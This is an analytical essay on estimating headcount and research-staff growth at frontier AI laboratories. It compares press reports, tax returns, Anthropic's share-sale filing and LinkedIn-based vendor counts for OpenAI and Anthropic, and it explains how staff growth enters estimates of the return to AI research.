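# Estimating Research Staff at Frontier AI Laboratories

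## What is counted, and why outsiders have to estimate it

Research staff at a frontier AI laboratory are the employees whose main work is to improve AI models or the methods for building them. A frontier laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains models at or near the best current capability. The Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Chinese ones are DeepSeek and a handful of others. Economists who study AI progress want to know how many research staff these companies have and how fast that number is growing, but no public data series exists.

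Private companies in the United States have no general duty to publish staff numbers. Google and Meta publish theirs only for the whole corporation, including advertising sales staff. When a laboratory does file a number, as Anthropic did in 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public, it covers every employee. A breakdown by role would also be useful to competitors, which is presumably why none of the laboratories publishes one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the laboratories for staff data split by seniority and between researchers and engineers, and warn that the number of employees may be a poor guide to the number of researchers.

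### One company, several numbers

Headcount is the number of people employed on a given date, whatever their job or hours. Full-time equivalent staff (FTE) is the sum of their working time, expressed as a number of full-time jobs. A hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 people on its payroll on December 31, 100 of them working half time and the rest full time, has a headcount of 1,000 and an FTE of 950.

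Of the 1,000 employees, 400 work in sales, finance, law, recruiting and similar jobs. The other 600 are technical staff, which includes both researchers and engineers: 120 research scientists, 130 research engineers who build and run experiments, 150 infrastructure engineers who keep the training clusters running, and 200 engineers who work on the products customers pay for. The research share is research staff divided by headcount, so it depends on how many of these technical groups are counted as research staff.

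| What one counts | People | Share of headcount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff | 600 | 60% |
| Scientists, research engineers and infrastructure engineers | 400 | 40% |
| Scientists and research engineers | 250 | 25% |
| Research scientists only | 120 | 12% |

The figure of 250 best fits the definition of research staff. Infrastructure engineers are hard to classify. An engineer who makes a training run 10% cheaper by rewriting the code that spreads it over thousands of chips has improved the method for building models, whatever department they work in.

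Contractors also complicate the count. Many of the people who write or grade training examples work for outside firms, and one laboratory may hire employees for a job that another contracts out. Two companies with the same headcount can therefore have quite different amounts of labor available.

These shares also change over time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce from the inside in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to an account of the study on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of all employees. Anthropic attributed this to the growth of its business functions and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build their own software. These tools also blur the category, since some people outside the technical teams now do work that used to define those teams.

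An outsider trying to estimate the 250 usually has to start from job titles, which are a poor guide. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers alike, so at a company that does this, the title could belong to any of the 600. More specific titles can also mislead. Anthropic's list of open positions, *Join our team*, includes a "Software Engineer, Research Tools," a "Staff Research Engineer," a "TPU Kernel Engineer" (someone who writes low-level code for Google's AI chips) and a "Communications Manager, Research." A search for "research" would pick up the communications manager and miss the kernel engineer, whose work may well make training cheaper. Analysts have better methods than a keyword search, but all of them require judging where research stops and engineering begins.

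### Where the figures come from

Nearly every figure in circulation goes back to profiles, the press, filings or job advertisements.

Profile data are employment records that employees write themselves on LinkedIn and similar sites, so a count of profiles is a count of people who name the company as their employer. An analyst can count profiles directly or buy an estimate from a data vendor, which may combine profiles with other material. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used headcounts from the vendor PitchBook for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They had roughly one figure a year for each company, starting in 2014 for DeepMind. PitchBook does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, so their measure of research labor includes all employees.

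Press reports give headcounts that journalists got from executives, employees or internal documents. These figures cover whatever the source had in mind, usually the whole company. The research group Epoch AI collects such reports, together with the companies' own statements, in a free database and rates each entry as "Confident" or "Likely." It tries to count full-time permanent staff and leave out part-time data contractors, but cautions that the companies do not all measure staff in the same way. For Google, it records only the staff of Google DeepMind. This skews comparisons, because a recruiter at OpenAI counts as OpenAI staff, while a recruiter doing the same job at Google may belong to another division and go uncounted. The database omits Alibaba, an important Chinese developer, for lack of data.

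Filings, the documents a company submits to a regulator, are the best source for a companywide total on a known date, because the company produces the figure itself and faces legal penalties if it misleads investors. One example is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes used Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) to report about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026. Annual accounts can help too, even when the staff number comes from elsewhere. Whitfill and Wu divided the total staff costs in DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements by their headcount estimates to get average wages.

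Job advertisements also come from the companies, but they count vacancies rather than staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found in early March 2026 that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. These percentages are not research shares, because a full research team advertises no roles and, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, a single posting may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The postings do suggest that a company's research share will fall if it fills its vacancies in roughly those proportions.

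### Measuring growth

For most purposes analysts care less about the level than about how fast it changes. If a company has H1 employees at time t1 and H2 at time t2, with time in years, the growth rate is

g = ln(H2/H1) / (t2 − t1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in log points per year. Raising e to the power g turns it back into a growth factor, the number by which the staff multiplies in a year. A doubling every year is 0.69 log points, a tripling is 1.10, and 0.85 log points is about 2.3x. The advantage of log points is that they add: a year at 0.85 followed by a year at 0.50 makes 1.35 in total.

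A one-month uncertainty in the date of a headcount can change the estimated growth rate by about 0.1 log points a year, as a press report from OpenAI's early expansion shows. The Information gave the company's headcount as 375 in February and 770 later the same year. The natural logarithm of 770/375 is 0.72. If the later count is from November, the gap is nine months and growth is 0.96 log points a year, a factor of 2.6. If it is from December, growth is 0.86 log points a year, a factor of 2.4.

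Incomplete data distorts growth rates less than levels, as long as coverage stays steady. If a vendor misses one employee in five in both years, its growth rate is exactly right because the error cancels in the ratio. But if its coverage improves from 80% to 90% over the year, its data overstates growth by 0.12 log points.

Changes in the research share cause a similar error. Research staff is headcount times research share, so its growth in log points is the sum of headcount growth and share growth. Suppose the invented laboratory doubles to 2,000 people in a year while its research staff goes from 250 to 400. Headcount grows by 0.69 log points. The share falls from 25% to 20%, which subtracts 0.22, so research staff grows by 0.47 log points, or a factor of 1.6. An analyst with only the headcount would report a factor of 2.0. The technical share of Anthropic's staff fell from 61% to 56%,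 a much smaller correction of about 0.09 log points over the whole period, but technical staff is a wider group than research staff, and the two shares may fall at different rates.

### Why the growth rate matters

The main users of these numbers want to know how AI progress responds to research effort. They measure progress as software efficiency, which rises as the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls. They then divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research input to estimate the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

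Cunningham and colleagues derive the ratio as follows. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. Let a be the percentage by which the flow of improvements rises when effort rises by 1%, and b the percentage by which it rises when existing efficiency is 1% higher. The proportional change in g_A over time is then

a·g_R − (1 − b)·g_A

More effort speeds up progress, but when b is below 1, past discoveries slow it down because new ideas become harder to find. If efficiency has been growing steadily, these two effects must cancel, and g_A/g_R equals a/(1 − b). The equality is exact only while growth is steady. Outsiders can therefore use two growth rates they can at least try to observe in place of the elasticities a and b, which nobody can observe directly.

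Suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that more efficient software amounts to a larger research workforce. If the return is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough effort for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, each round provides less effort than the next one needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second requirement, that AI become able to do a growing share of research tasks fast enough. The return for that requirement is also calculated by dividing by growth in research inputs.

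The denominator is research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a mix of human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI systems that help with research. They weight each input's growth by its share of spending. They put efficiency growth at a factor of three a year. Because they don't have the spending shares, they put effort growth at a factor of three as well, which gives a ratio of ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

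*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth figures of 1.1 log points for efficiency, 0.85 for research labor and 1.3 for computing power, with about two thirds of the weight on computing power. If people were the only input, the return would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. With both inputs weighted, effort grows by 1.15 log points and the return is 0.96. If the labor figure is too high because it includes salespeople, and research staff grew by only 0.6 log points, or 1.8x a year, the weighted return becomes 1.03. A plausible mistake about who counts as a researcher can therefore move the return from below 1 to above 1.

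The difference between 0.96 and 1.03 matters little, because Ho and Whitfill go on to cut the return by a factor of about three, arguing that extra researchers achieve less without extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The main problem is the numerator, since perfect knowledge of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, against 24% for all the other inputs together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out another problem, which no staff count can fix. The existing estimates come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to research may have depended on more chips.

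The human part of the denominator is probably shrinking, too. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody has a good way to convert hours of agent time into hours of researcher time. Staff counts are therefore most useful for the years before agents did much of the work, which are also the years that most estimates of the return are based on.

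### The laboratories and the whole field

AI researchers worldwide far outnumber the staff of the frontier laboratories, and figures for the two groups are easy to confuse. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a starting value of $5 billion for yearly spending on software research. To get this value, it takes a count of about 20,000 people who had written machine learning papers in 2019, scales it up to 50,000 researchers "for a ballpark figure," and multiplies by $100,000 each. (One heading in the appendix gives $10 billion, but the calculation and the parameter table both give $5 billion.) It allows for an error of a factor of five in either direction on the spending.

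The 50,000 figure is an openly labeled guess, but it indicates the field's scale. Anthropic's entire headcount in September 2026, including lawyers and salespeople, was about a tenth of it. The $100,000 figure fits the laboratories less well than the 50,000 fits the field. EconoTimes put Anthropic's personnel expenses for the first half of 2026 at $3.152 billion. That is nearly $600,000 per employee for six months, even using the larger September headcount.

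Field-wide counts depend on who qualifies. The Montreal startup Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people could build machine learning systems, while the Chinese internet company Tencent, which included industry practitioners in its count, estimated 200,000 to 300,000 (IndustryWeek, *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*). Growth rates differ too. VentureBeat (2019) reported that 21 leading AI conferences had 22,400 authors in 2018, up 19% in a year, while the number of people describing themselves on LinkedIn as AI professionals had risen 66% in a year, to more than 36,000. Changing a LinkedIn profile is easier than getting a paper into a leading conference, and some of the 66% increase may come from people who relabeled the jobs they already had.

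The group to count in the denominator depends on whose efficiency the numerator measures. For frontier models, the laboratories' own staff are the closer match, since outsiders cannot build on methods that the laboratories keep private. The match is imperfect because laboratories also use published work from universities and from each other, and a count of only a laboratory's own staff leaves out the researchers who did that work.

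## OpenAI: press reports compared with LinkedIn counts

Published figures for OpenAI's headcount differ by a factor of about two. In March 2026 journalists put it at about 4,500. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, a page of workforce estimates from the data vendor Revelio Labs, gives 8,532 for the same quarter. Applying the same research share to both totals produces researcher counts that differ by the same factor, so an analyst has to settle the total first.

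### Tax returns, press reports and an unpublished filing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and American nonprofits have to file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which gives the number of individuals employed during the calendar year. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the guide to Epoch AI's company database, uses OpenAI's 2016 figure of 52 as its example. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* includes a copy of the 2018 return, which gives 113. These counts include people who left during the year, so the year-end headcounts were probably a little lower.

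From 2019 the returns no longer measure the workforce, because OpenAI created a for-profit company that year and moved its staff into it. The returns list top earners' pay from the nonprofit separately from their pay from related organizations, so the yearly figures in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show the move. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned $175,000 from the nonprofit and nothing from related organizations in 2018, but by 2020 all of his reported pay, $298,372, came from related organizations. The returns list 11 employees for 2020, two for 2023 and one for 2024. The two in 2023 were apparently Chris Clark, the secretary and treasurer, and Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days that November and earned $3,720.

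For later years, outsiders depend on press reports. The Information put OpenAI's headcount at 375 in early 2023 (it gave the month as February, while the reference site Longterm Wiki gives January) and at 770 that November, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The 770 figure is the best-attested in the series because more than 700 employees signed their names to a threat to leave with Altman.

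The most informative recent report is from March 2026, when Bloomberg relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026). The Financial Times cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Five days later, *OpenAI*, an organization chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy published by The Information, also gave roughly 4,500.

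A registration statement would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI's was still not public in early December 2026, so it provides no staff figure yet. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on June 8 that the company had submitted the statement confidentially, which lets the regulator review a draft that OpenAI has to publish only shortly before it starts marketing the shares. OpenAI has since postponed the sale. Altman ruled out 2026 in September (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and the target on December 1 was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

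| Date | Employees | Source | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 52 | You and colleagues | Tax return; everyone employed during the year |
| 2018 | 113 | Siviq | Tax return; everyone employed during the year |
| Early 2023 | 375 | The Information | Press report |
| November 2023 | 770 | The Information | Press report |
| March 21, 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley | Press report, two unnamed insiders |
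| March 26, 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues | Press organization chart |
| July 16, 2026 | Roughly 4,500 | Palazzolo | Same chart, probably out of date |
| End of 2026 | About 8,000 | Tetley | Hiring plan, not a count |

### Epoch AI's rules and the age of a figure

Epoch AI launched its database on September 30, 2025, with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and still maintains it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives the last update as November 23, 2026. Epoch AI uses only public reports and excludes proprietary databases such as PitchBook's because it wants to offer a free resource whose sources anyone can check.

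In the guide, a "Confident" rating means a primary or official source with a specific figure, "Likely" means a reliable secondary source, such as a credible news report, and "Uncertain" is for weaker sources and vague claims. By these rules the Financial Times figure of 4,500 is "Likely." The label "Media report" covers only information that an outlet got for itself, usually from an insider or from documents, so an article that merely repeats a number doesn't qualify. Each staff record also has a type: the full company, the main AI division, a smaller division or single role, or contractors.

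These ratings describe the quality of the source, but a good source can still measure something slightly different from the headcount on the listed date. The figure of 52 employees for 2016 is rated "Confident" and dated December 31, 2016, although the tax return covers everyone who worked at OpenAI during the year. The record also lists December 31, 2016 as the publication date, which can't be right for a return covering the whole of 2016.

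Each record has a date for the count and a date of publication, but the count date is often unknown. Epoch AI warns that a reported staff count may rely on a number obtained months earlier. If a company's staff doubles every year, a three-month-old count is 16% too low and a six-month-old one is 29% too low. Old figures therefore make the press series too low whenever a company is growing.

OpenAI's organization chart probably repeats an old headcount under a new date. The July version of Palazzolo's *OpenAI* still listed roughly 4,500 employees on July 16, 2026, the same as in March. Steady growth from 4,500 in March to 8,000 at the end of December would have produced about 5,700 by then. OpenAI may have nearly stopped hiring in the spring, but more probably nobody had updated the figure, since the sentences around it had not changed either. An analyst who accepted both dates would calculate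 a growth rate of zero.

Reports are also rare. The 2025 guide counted 40 staff records for seven companies. The newer version from Epoch AI has 51 records for 11 companies, of which the main graph leaves out four. For most months, then, nobody has reported a figure, and an analyst who needs one has to interpolate. If H1 is the count at time t1 and H2 the count at time t2, steady proportional growth gives, for a time t in between,

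H(t) = H1 · (H2/H1)^((t − t1)/(t2 − t1))

OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 in March 2026. The formula estimates the headcount at the midpoint, January 2025, as the square root of 770 × 4,500, or about 1,860. A straight line between the two counts would give 2,635. The curve is the better guess for a company that hires in proportion to its size, but it can't show a hiring freeze or a wave of departures. For example, the curve from 113 employees in 2018 to 375 in early 2023 rises smoothly through the months around the end of 2020, when a group of senior staff left to found Anthropic.

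Staff numbers after the last press report have to be extrapolated. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI assumes that staff has kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. For OpenAI in late 2026, the result depends on the growth rate and the starting date. The press counts from November 2023 and March 2026 imply growth of 0.76 log points a year, or 2.1x. Applying that rate from March gives about 7,700 employees in early December. If the March count of 4,500 was still correct in July, applying the rate from July gives about 6,000. The higher estimate is close to OpenAI's own plan, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, mentions reports that sales growth has stalled, which could have slowed hiring.

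### How a LinkedIn count is made

A count of profiles is appealing because it can be repeated every month. Vendors don't publish their full methods, but their inputs can include scraped LinkedIn profiles, company surveys, and news reports. Any count that starts from profiles involves roughly the same steps, and most of them can make the result too high or too low.

The vendor first collects public profiles, so its count leaves out employees who don't have one. Some researchers hide their profiles to avoid recruiters, so the count may miss a larger share of researchers than of salespeople, who want strangers to find them.

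Next the vendor matches each profile to an employer. It has to recognize "OpenAI" and "Open AI" as the same company, and tell both apart from a consultancy that advertises its OpenAI expertise. Missed matches lower the count, and false matches raise it. Revelio, for example, files its OpenAI figures under "OpenAI Foundation," the current name of the nonprofit, and classes it as a financial services company. It lists 4,725 employees there at the end of 2024, but the nonprofit's tax return for that year lists one. Revelio has evidently assigned the company's staff to the wrong legal entity. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 people in December 2025 for OpenAI's operating subsidiary. If these people are not among the 7,450 listed under the foundation at the time, the foundation figure is about 6% below Revelio's combined total. If they are, adding the two figures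 counts them twice.

Duplicates are a smaller problem. Some people have an old profile and a new one, or appear on several sites, and counting them more than once raises the total. Merging different people who share a name lowers it.

The vendor then has to exclude contractors and false claims. LinkedIn lets users name an employer without proving that they work there. The count rises when OpenAI is listed by people who grade training examples for an outside firm, developers who build on its software, or fraudsters. Filters that remove sparse or unusual profiles also remove some real employees, which lowers the count. This step probably causes the largest errors for a company as famous as OpenAI.

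Late profile updates can also make LinkedIn counts inaccurate. New employees often wait before they update a profile, and people who leave may not update theirs until they have another job. Suppose a laboratory hires 300 people a month and loses 50, and that new staff update their profiles two months late and leavers four months late. The count then misses 600 current employees and includes 200 former ones, so it is 400 too low. ETO, a Georgetown project whose company tracker draws on Revelio's data, cautions that recent hires may be missing. A vendor that recalculates its past counts will revise recent months upward as the late updates come in.

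Finally the vendor may scale the result up for employees without profiles. If N is the number of profiles left after removing duplicates, f the share of them that don't belong to employees, and c the share of real employees who have a profile, then

headcount = N · (1 − f)/c

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees and 91% of them have profiles, which makes 4,550 real profiles. Another 1,950 people falsely claim to work there, so the vendor finds 6,500 profiles and the false-claim rate is 30%. The vendor knows only the 6,500 and has to guess both rates.

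| Assumed false-claim rate | Assumed coverage | Estimated headcount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 95% | 4,105 |
| 30% | 91% | 5,000 |
| 15% | 85% | 6,500 |
| 10% | 80% | 7,313 |

None of these guesses is absurd, yet the highest estimate is almost 80% above the lowest. In the third row, the two corrections cancel exactly, so a vendor that makes no corrections gets the same estimate as one that makes both incorrectly.

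### How far apart the figures are

Revelio's series goes back far enough to check against the press at three dates.

| Date | Revelio Labs | Nearest press figure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | 2,360 | 375 (early 2023) | 6.3 |
| End of 2023 | 3,124 | 770 (November 2023) | 4.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8,532 | About 4,500 (March 2026) | 1.9 |

The middle row is the strongest evidence that the LinkedIn counts are too high. OpenAI had 770 employees when more than 700 of them signed a threat to leave, so it did not have 3,124 six weeks later. About five in six of the people in Revelio's count for the end of 2022 can't have been on OpenAI's staff.

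The March 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to almost double its staff to about 8,000, but Revelio's count was already above 8,000.

Revelio's regional figures suggest who some of the extra people are. Of the 10,021 employees it shows for June 2026, 427 are in South Asia, with an estimated median salary of $13,000, and 102 are in sub-Saharan Africa. Contractors and false claims seem likelier there than employees. Another 682 are in Northern Europe. OpenAI UK Ltd's accounts list 110 employees, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report from October 2026. The comparison is loose, because the region includes more than Britain and the accounts cover an earlier period. But even if the British staff had tripled since, about half of the 682 would have to work elsewhere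 in the region for Revelio's count to be right. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa together make up only 5% of the total, so most of the excess must be in North America, where Revelio has 7,457 people and false claims are harder to spot.

*OpenAI* (2025), by Clay, a company that sells contact data, lists 5,312 employees on June 2, 2025, and 5,527 a week later. Growth at that pace would multiply the staff by about eight in a year, so at least part of the increase must come from how the data was collected. Revelio's count for the same quarter was 5,687, within 3% of Clay's second figure. If both vendors draw on the same profiles, this agreement is weak evidence that either count is accurate, because both would include the same false claims.

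At the low end, Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gave a total of 2,659 on April 22, 2026, but placed 5,012 employees in New York alone. SQ Magazine attributes the same 2,659 to an analysis from July 2025. Interpolating between the press reports gives about 2,600 for that month, so the number may have been roughly right then, but by April 2026 it was at least nine months old. SQ Magazine also lists 6,400 for July 2025, and 7,077 for a count that includes contract workers.

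Analysts often get vendor estimates second-hand, through posts such as the timeline of OpenAI's employee count in Mortensen (2024). Some estimates are dated only to the month or year, so the analyst has to pick a day. If half the points in a series are dated only to the year, that choice can change the growth factor by as much as 0.4.

The gap between vendor estimates and press reports seems to vary by vendor. A September 2025 collection consists mostly of estimates from vendors such as PitchBook, LeadIQ and RocketReach. Its figures for OpenAI were close to the press reports until the end of 2023 and about twice as high afterward. A trend line through them gives about 7,400 employees in 2025 and growth of 2.0x a year, compared with 1.7x a year for a line through Epoch AI's press-based figures. Extended to 2027, the collection's line reaches about 26,000 employees and Epoch AI's reaches about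 7,400.

The second line has since proved too slow, though by much less than the first is too fast. OpenAI planned to pass 7,400 employees before the end of 2026. The second line is probably too slow because it covers the whole history, averaging the slow early years with the fast recent ones. Headcount grew about 1.6x a year from 2016 (52 employees) to March 2026 (4,500), compared with 2.1x a year since November 2023.

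### Why the press figures deserve more trust

Outdated press figures can explain only part of the gap. If OpenAI's staff was doubling every year, the figure of 4,500 reported in March 2026 would have had to be 11 months old for Revelio's count of 8,532 to be correct. People with direct knowledge of the hiring plan are unlikely to have used a figure that old.

Contractors may explain more of the gap, since Epoch AI tries to exclude them and profile counts often include them. If so, both numbers could be accurate, but for different groups, and the larger might be a useful rough measure of all the labor OpenAI buys. Contractors are a less plausible explanation for the early figures, because OpenAI would have needed more than 2,300 of them in late 2023, all listing it as their employer.

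False claims of working at OpenAI fit the pattern better, since the excess was already large when the company was small. If Revelio's 8,532 were a raw count and 90% of real employees had profiles, 53% of the people counted would not work at OpenAI. That seems high for a vendor that filters its data at all. If Revelio scales up its counts to include employees without profiles, that could explain some of the excess.

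Vendors have an incentive to be accurate because they sell their numbers, but many of their customers are sales teams, for whom a missing contact is worse than a spurious one. Journalists at The Information or the Financial Times can also be wrong, and they often print round numbers without saying whom these include, but they talk to people who can see the staff list. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who is better placed than any vendor to notice a twofold error, has cautioned against the higher figures.

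Press reports are therefore the better source for OpenAI's headcount. Their advantage is less clear for growth, because there are so few of them and vendor errors that stay proportional to headcount cancel out. The vendors' errors have not stayed proportional, however. Vendor figures that matched the press reports at the end of 2023 but were twice as high by September 2025 overstate growth over that period by about 0.4 log points a year. Revelio's figures understate growth, because their excess over the press figures was large from the start and then grew more slowly than the company. They imply growth of 1.6x a year from the end of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.1x in the press reports. Errors of this size matter for estimates of research labor growth that use vendor data, including Whitfill and Wu's, which rely on PitchBook.

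Profile data can still help with timing. Revelio's count rose by 44% in the year to June 2025 and by 76% in the year to June 2026, which suggests that OpenAI's hiring sped up. The press reports are too sparse to show this. Some of the rise, though, may come from more people claiming to work at OpenAI as it became better known. The safest approach is to base the headcount curve on press counts at least a year apart, and to use a vendor's series only to judge whether growth between those counts came early or late.

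## Anthropic: outside estimates tested against its share-sale filing

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has made its registration statement public, so outside estimates can be checked against a disclosed headcount. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and Anthropic amended it on November 2. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale at $83 a share. According to EconoTimes, the company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

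American securities rules require a company to disclose its number of employees if investors need it to understand the business, but they don't define who counts as an employee. Anthropic has a mild incentive to count narrowly because it presents a small workforce as a strength. Its filing reports revenue per employee, which is higher if contractors are left out. According to one account of its hiring, discussed below, Anthropic outsources some of its support tickets, and the people who answer them are presumably not its employees. Still, the legal risk of misleading investors makes a large error unlikely.

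### Growth since 2023

The two counts are 1.75 years apart, so the growth rate is

g = ln(5,300/940) / 1.75 = 0.99 log points per year

or 2.7x a year. Rounding hardly matters here. If the true counts lie anywhere between 935 and 945 and between 5,250 and 5,350, growth is still between 0.98 and 1.00 log points.

Loose wording causes larger errors. *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Business Insider story on the amended filing and puts the workforce at five times its size at the end of 2024. The disclosed counts make it 5.6 times. An analyst who had only the end-2024 count of 940 and the multiple of five would estimate 4,700 employees and annual growth of 0.92 log points, or 2.5x.

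The best figures for the years before the filing's first count come from the press. In *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Akash Pasricha of The Information wrote that Anthropic had grown to 300 employees from 85 at the start of the year. The year was 2023, because Pasricha also reported that OpenAI had 770 employees at the time, which was its headcount in November 2023. It can't have been 2024, because Anthropic ended that year with 940 people.

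An increase from 85 to 300 is 1.26 log points, or 3.5x. If Pasricha's count dates from late November, the increase took about eleven months, and the annual rate was closer to 1.4 log points, or 4x. Either way, Anthropic was growing much faster than the other companies in the article. OpenAI had roughly doubled since February, the model developer Cohere had grown from 150 to 275, and the video company Synthesia had grown from 139 to 300.

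| Date | Employees | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | Filing, via EconoTimes |
| September 30, 2025 | About 2,000 | Calculated below from revenue per employee |
| September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Filing, via EconoTimes |

Growth has slowed a little as the company has become larger. The workforce grew at least 3.5x in 2023, around 3x in 2024 (somewhat less if the figure of 300 dates from November rather than December), and 2.7x a year since. It is 62 times as large as at the start of 2023, an average growth of 3.0x a year.

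The latest count is two months old. At the same rate of growth, Anthropic would have about 6,300 employees in early December 2026, within the range of 6,000 to 7,700 extrapolated for OpenAI. The two companies may now be about the same size, although OpenAI had more than twice as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2023.

### A count for September 2025

Two counts 21 months apart give the average rate of growth but don't show how that rate varied. Anthropic might have hired most of these people in 2026, for example. The filing contains enough information to work out a rough count for September 2025 in a few steps.

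EconoTimes reports revenue per employee of $1.4 million for the 12 months to September 30, 2025, and just over $6.6 million for the 12 months to September 30, 2026. Dividing each year's revenue by its revenue per employee gives a headcount, but interpreting it requires knowing whether Anthropic used the headcount on the last day or an average over the year.

The ratio of $6.6 million in revenue per employee uses the headcount on the last day of the 12 months, not the average. Multiplying it by the last day's 5,300 employees gives revenue of $35.0 billion for the full period. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $1.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025. This is plausible, since revenue in the quarter before it was about $1.4 billion. The average headcount over the 12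 months was perhaps 3,400, which would give only $22 billion, far less than Anthropic earned in nine of those months.

For the earlier period, Kabir's figure of 1,200% revenue growth implies that revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $33.24 billion divided by 13, or $2.56 billion. Revenue for the last quarter of 2024 is missing. It was probably below $0.58 billion, the average for the first two quarters of 2025, because revenue was rising quickly. Extending the growth of 2025 backward suggests about $0.22 billion, which brings the 12-month total to $2.78 billion. Dividing that by $1.4 million per employee gives about 2,000 employees. With the least favorable rounding and the most extreme values for the missing quarter, the result could range from 1,700 to 2,400.

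Steady growth from 940 to 5,300 would have put the headcount at 1,970 on that date. The data are too imprecise to expect such close agreement, but it still makes a large burst of hiring in 2026 unlikely and justifies using the steady curve to estimate headcounts for other dates.

*Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's own employment study by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, reports that the company tripled in size over the past year. Growth from about 2,000 to 5,300 is a factor of 2.65, so "tripled" looks like rounding. The same article reports that in an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers had cut hiring because of AI. The total shows no slowdown, but the estimate for September 2025 is too rough to rule out a modest one, since it allows for growth of between 2.2x and 3.1x over the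 following year.

The disclosed counts also make it possible to check a claim about how long people have worked there. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. If a company grows steadily at rate g and nobody leaves, half of its staff joined after the date when it was half its present size, so the median tenure is

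ln(2) / g = 0.69 / 0.99 = 0.70 years

or 8.4 months. Departures shorten it. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, regardless of how long they have been there, one adds 0.1 to g and gets 7.6 months. Kedrosky's nine months is therefore slightly long but about right. It is weak support for the disclosed headcounts, because Kedrosky may well have started from them.

### How far off were the outsiders?

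A fair test compares an outside estimate with the disclosed headcount for the same date. The filing's dates rarely match those of the outside estimates, so most comparisons need interpolation.

In June 2026 *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, an article written for sales teams, put the workforce at about 5,000. The steady curve gives about 3,950 for the middle of that month and doesn't reach 5,000 until early September. The estimate was therefore about 26% too high, or not quite three months early. (It also spoiled the headline. Dividing the article's $47 billion in annualized revenue by 3,950 gives $11.9 million per employee.)

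The error depends on the assumption of steady growth. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees in June, it added only 300 in the next three and a half months, after adding about 3,000 in the previous eight and a half. A company's hiring might slow that abruptly, but nothing else in the record suggests that Anthropic's did.

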